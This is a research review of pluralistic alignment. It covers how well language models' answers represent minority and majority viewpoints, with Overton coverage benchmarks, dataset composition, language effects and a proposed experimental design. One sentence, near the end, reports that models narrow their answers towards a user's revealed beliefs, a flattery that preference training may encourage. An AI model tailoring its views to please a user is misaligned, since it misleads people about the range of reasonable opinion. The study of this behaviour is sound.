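*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured Overton coverage, the share of the reasonable views on a question that a single answer includes. The researchers recruited 1,208 people, chosen to represent the US population, and asked each about three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well answers from eight models represented that view. The researchers then grouped participants by their votes and counted a group's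 view as covered if its members rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

They found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that satisfied only two of the six, the largest (held by about 61% of participants) and another held by about 5%, would score 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its support, so the same answer would score about 0.66.

| Measure | All viewpoints equal | Weighted by support |
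|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Covering one viewpoint per question (the largest, when weighted) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covers it | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The models scored higher when larger viewpoints counted for more, so people with common views were more likely to feel represented. Assuming coverage depends only on whether a viewpoint is the largest, these averages imply that the models covered the largest about 60% of the time and each smaller one about 35%. This gap is the clearest sign in released models that people with rare views fare worse, but the estimate is rough. Each question had only about 60 respondents, so the result for a viewpoint held by 5% of them depends on about three people's ratings.

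The majority often felt unrepresented too. Every model except DeepSeek V3 scored lower on the weighted measure than a model that covered only the largest viewpoint would have. An objective that simply favoured the majority shouldn't produce this result. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups contain more varied opinions about whether an answer represents them, which makes the average of 4 harder to reach.

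*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) also found gaps between book reviews written by people and those written by models. GPT-4.1 covered at most 62.7% of the topics people raised, even when the researchers asked it to adopt different personas. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B did better.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) tested five open models on creative tasks, including Harry Potter fan fiction. On average, 47% of a set of human-written passages had a close counterpart in the models' stories, compared with 89% in an equal number of other human passages. The gap was widest for unusual passages. This resembles the pull towards a centre that Bao and colleagues describe, but an unusual story isn't the same as a minority preference. The study tested only instruction-tuned models, so it can't show which stage of training narrowed the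 range.

Santurkar and others had already found substantial gaps between models' answers to opinion surveys and the views of different demographic groups in a 2023 study cited by Yang and colleagues. Even the 2026 studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their figures may not hold for current systems. Coverage scores also rarely show which people a model leaves out. In their survey of 70 works on pluralistic alignment, Wu and Bodhwani found four eligible studies of Overton coverage for whole populations, but none that compared countries or subgroups.

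### Causes other than the averaged loss

Zhang and colleagues had a language-model judge compare answers to the prompts in PRISM and always choose the one closest to a single value, such as traditional values. All the training labels therefore came from one point of view, with no averaging across people. Yet when the answers to choose from were ordinary samples, even from 21 different models, training on them barely changed behaviour, and the trained models beat the originals only about half the time.

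A judge can't choose an answer that isn't among the samples. For the survey prompts, only 15% of sets of four ordinary samples contained an answer expressing traditional values. This rose to 60% when the researchers asked one model to write four answers with diverse values. Fine-tuned models then won about 70–90% of comparisons with the originals. If a minority can't get what it wants from ordinary samples even when it provides all of the feedback, changing how much weight training gives each person won't help it much.

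Limited choice isn't the whole explanation, though. Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset from the more varied answers, but Eldagla and colleagues still found almost no gain from adding personal reward terms on it.

The 21 models expressed different values depending on the language of the prompt. Their lean towards secular-rational and self-expression values was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values. The pretraining text in each language is a likely cause, although developers may also collect different feedback in each. Chua and colleagues cite a finding by Wang and others that multilingual models lean towards English-speaking cultures even when people use other languages, and that RLHF-style training can increase this lean. If so, pretraining and preference training both contribute to it.

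A model can also become less varied without losing much of value. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) attributes most of the apparent drop in diversity after alignment to models no longer giving irrelevant or unhelpful answers and merging the content of several answers into one longer answer. Alignment by prompting alone, which involves no training on people's comparisons, had the same effects.

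Zhang and colleagues report that HH, an older public dataset, has 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 annotators. Even a random sample of that size would include only about six people from a minority making up 5% of the population, and HH isn't balanced by age, gender or ethnicity. It also doesn't identify who made each choice, so nobody can check how minority annotators fared.

Written guidelines tell annotators which qualities to reward, and safety rules keep models from expressing some views regardless of what annotators prefer. *POW* (2025) found that the range of political views models would express differed between providers. Most models rarely expressed authoritarian-left or liberal-right positions. These rules are a plausible reason for the differences between providers, but providers also use different feedback and training text, so the comparison doesn't establish the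 cause.

A policy of neutrality could also narrow answers, because a bland answer that offends nobody may not represent anyone's views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that raters in another study tended to see models with higher Overton coverage as more politically slanted. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.41, but with only seven models it could easily be due to chance.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover fewer viewpoints after a user reveals their beliefs. Preference training may encourage this flattery, but it pulls answers toward that user's view rather than the majority's.

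### What would isolate the objective's own effect

An experiment would have to hold all these causes fixed and change only how training combines people's judgements. Everyone would judge the same deliberately varied answers under the same instructions, and the researchers would record who made each choice. Some people would judge the same pair of answers twice, with enough time in between to forget their first choice, so the researchers could estimate how often people contradict themselves.

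The researchers would then train three copies of one base model on these judgements, with the same limit on how far each copy may move from the base. One copy would use the pooled loss and another a different objective, such as max-min. A third, trained only on the minority's feedback, would show how well the model could have served that group. New participants from both groups would compare the answers without knowing which copy produced each one.

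Both groups have to take part because the minority's gains must be weighed against any losses for everyone else. The researchers should also repeat the analysis with a randomly chosen "minority" of the same size. Pooling shouldn't systematically harm a random group, so any apparent loss for that group would show how much of the real minority's loss could be due to chance.

Researchers have carried out parts of this design. Simulations by Chakraborty and colleagues and in *SharedRep-RLHF* vary the groups' shares or the training objective while controlling what each group wants. They isolate the effect well, but only for artificial annotators whose disagreements the researchers chose. Ali and colleagues used real people and changed how the training data handled disagreement, but they measured toxicity instead of asking minority members which model served them better. Neither their study nor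 those of released models carried out the whole design, so we still don't know how much the objective itself affects real minorities.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two models' win rates, the missing comparison would need only about 1,600 independent judgements of each model by members of the minority. Community Alignment could already supply much of the training feedback. It includes 2,582 prompts with judgements from at least ten people each, and the median annotator contributed 67 comparisons.
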